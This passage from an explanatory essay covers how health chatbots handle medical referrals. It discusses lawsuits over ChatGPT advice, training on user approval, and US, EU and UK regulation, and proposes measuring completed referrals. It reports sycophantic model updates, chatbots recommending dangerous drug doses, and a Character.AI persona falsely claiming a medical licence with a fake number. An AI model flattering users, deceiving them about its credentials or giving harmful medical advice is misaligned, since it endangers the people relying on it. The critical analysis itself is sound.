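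OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Quartz (2026) reports that the suit lists eight causes of action and asks the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a product that did not exist when Winters fell ill. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes another case, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs.

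Lawsuits like these may encourage caution, but they come a year or more after the conversation, while A/B test results come within days. A company can also respond to a lawsuit by adding disclaimers, which cost less than making sure that sick people reach a doctor.

The need to keep customers' trust gives companies a longer-term reason to make good referrals. OpenAI argues that people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul". A health service or insurer choosing a chatbot could also demand evidence of safety. This incentive works only if customers can tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one. Individual users usually can't, but a large buyer that follows thousands of patients might be able to.

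The errors in published tests don't show whether training on approval or fear of liability has the stronger effect. Training on approval would produce softer advice in open conversation and a tendency to back down when the user objects, while fear of liability would produce needless referrals for minor complaints. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies and over-triaged minor complaints in the same test, and a badly placed threshold or a failure to ask a necessary question could explain either error without any commercial motive.

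To separate the causes, researchers would need to give the same triage cases to two versions of a model that differ only in whether user approval counted in training. OpenAI could run something close to this test by comparing the April 2025 update with the version that replaced it, although the update also contained other changes. Outside researchers can't run this test because they have no access to the training.

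### Wellness products, decision support and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. According to FDA slides, American law doesn't count software as a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that reminds the bookkeeper to drink water and go to bed on time would therefore not be a device. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises wellness software makers to keep their claims to general wellness and away from specific diseases.

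Some software for clinicians is also exempt. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
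4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A program that gave the bookkeeper's GP a list of possible diagnoses, with the reasons for each, could meet them. Urgent predictions are treated differently. In one of the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event is not subject to enforcement, but the same software is a regulated device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

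The bookkeeper's chatbot fails the third condition because it advises her rather than her doctor. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency may still choose not to enforce the rules, because the guidance leaves in place older policies of not enforcing them for some lower-risk software. Its policy on mobile medical applications, for example, covers programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. It is unclear whether a chatbot that makes up its own questions counts as using a checklist.

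A company can also argue that it never intended a medical use, as OpenAI does when it says that Health in ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Relying on this argument can discourage good referrals. A cautious lawyer might prefer "consult a professional if you are concerned" to "see your GP this week, because coughing now brings on the pain", because the second looks more like a medical recommendation.

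### State laws and the Pennsylvania lawsuit

American states have mostly regulated what an AI system claims to be. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using words that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The overdose suit relies partly on a California provision of this kind. A chatbot that identifies itself as software and then gives the bookkeeper a confident wrong answer would not break this rule.

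Other laws restrict the use of AI in therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois law, House Bill 1806, reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. A chatbot can comply by refusing to talk, but this still leaves the user without a therapist. These laws also don't cover physical symptoms such as headaches.

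California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, comes closer to requiring referral. It requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report how many of these referral notices they issue each year, though the count won't show how many people contacted the service.

According to the law firm Dechert, New York Senate Bill S7263A would prevent operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and would set penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state senate passed the bill in May 2026, but the Assembly had not yet voted on it as of June.

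Pennsylvania has used a much older kind of law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator told a character named Emilie, labelled a doctor of psychiatry, that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character raised the possibility of depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", then claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

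No clinician was waiting to take over, even though an offer to book an assessment sounds like a referral. The Shapiro Administration, which announced the suit, is seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals.

According to Dechert, the company argues that its characters are fictional, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that a user who knows this can't reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said. This argument may be weaker here than in a suit for damages, because the Medical Practice Act, as quoted in the state's petition, allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. Even if Pennsylvania wins, the ruling may not apply to a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor, because the case rests on Emilie's false credentials.

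### The EU and UK positions

European device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow an older EU directive, under which makers of some symptom checkers have put their products in the lowest class and certified them themselves. In both places, a general chatbot whose maker intends no medical purpose may fall outside the device rules even if millions of people ask it about symptoms.

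The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not a product has a medical purpose. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm. An app that used guilt to keep a sick user from leaving might break this rule, but a company that tested two versions of its app and chose the one with more return visits probably would not. The Act treats systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires risk management and human oversight for them, but it doesn't set rules for when such a system must refer someone to a clinician.

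| Rule | Does it require referral? | What it mainly restricts | Effect on repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | No general duty | Software with a medical purpose | None specific |
| California AB 489 | No | Implying that a licensed human is giving the advice | None |
| California SB 243 | Yes, to crisis services | Companion chatbots | Break reminders for known minors |
| Illinois HB 1806 | No | Therapy by AI | None |
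| Pennsylvania Medical Practice Act | No | Practising medicine without a licence | None |
| EU and UK device rules | No general duty | Software with a medical purpose | None specific |
| EU AI Act | No | Manipulation and undisclosed AI | Only if the product is manipulative |

A chatbot that says it is AI could therefore comply with most of these rules even while telling the bookkeeper for the fourth time that she has tension headaches. The device rules are the most likely exception, but they apply only if a regulator decides that the product has a medical purpose and enforces them.

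### Measuring completed referrals

A company could change the result of the A/B test by counting something else. The completed referral rate is the share of people who needed a clinician and saw one in time:

completed referral rate = people who needed care and received it in time / people who needed care.

In the invented test, the rate is 30% for the reassuring reply and 65% for the referring one. The company should report unneeded visits alongside this rate, because neither kind of error is enough on its own to judge a chatbot. A raw count of referrals would be a poor substitute, particularly for a company that sells the appointments.

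The denominator is hard to measure because clinicians would have to review a random sample of conversations, including those in which the chatbot gave reassurance, without knowing which version the user saw. The sample would have to be large because serious causes are rare. An easier substitute is to follow everyone who reports a red flag and count how many a clinician has assessed by the deadline.

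The chatbot could ask users afterwards whether they saw a clinician, but those who became seriously ill may not answer. Connected medical records could fill some of the gaps if users agree. The company would also have to exclude replies to these follow-up questions from its count of return visits, or it would be crediting itself for visits that its own questions prompted.

The measure matters only if a poor result can stop a release. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It could apply the same rule to referral and block any launch that reduces completed referrals, even if return visits rise. The drawback is that releases would be delayed for weeks while the company waited for the appointments to take place.

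### Independent audits and training data

An outside auditor could test the finished product with cases the company has never seen, including repeated sessions that add no new facts. Auditors would need to test every update before release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and the sycophantic one was fully available for only three days before the company began to withdraw it, so an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it. Auditors would also need to test any change to the hidden instructions, since one line can alter how many people a chatbot refers. They should see which signals the company used in training and which results decided the launch, because they can't learn either from transcripts. A regulator or a large buyer should choose the auditor, so that leniency doesn't help an auditor win the next contract.

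When training chatbots on conversations about symptoms, companies could also base rewards on clinicians' judgements and known outcomes instead of engagement data such as return visits, session length and thumbs-up ratings. A thumbs-down is still worth checking, since it may mean that the chatbot misunderstood a symptom. But it may also mean that the user didn't want to hear that she needed a doctor, so a clinician should look at the conversation before anyone uses it for training.

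OpenAI took a partial step in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health and said it would not use conversations in that separate health space to train its main models. But people with access to the space had most of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. To protect those too, a company would have to identify health conversations wherever they occur, including ones that start on another subject.

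Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model that learns to agree with people in conversations about essays and holidays could do the same with a patient. The company would still need to run the triage cases on the fully trained model and compare the results with those of the version it replaces.
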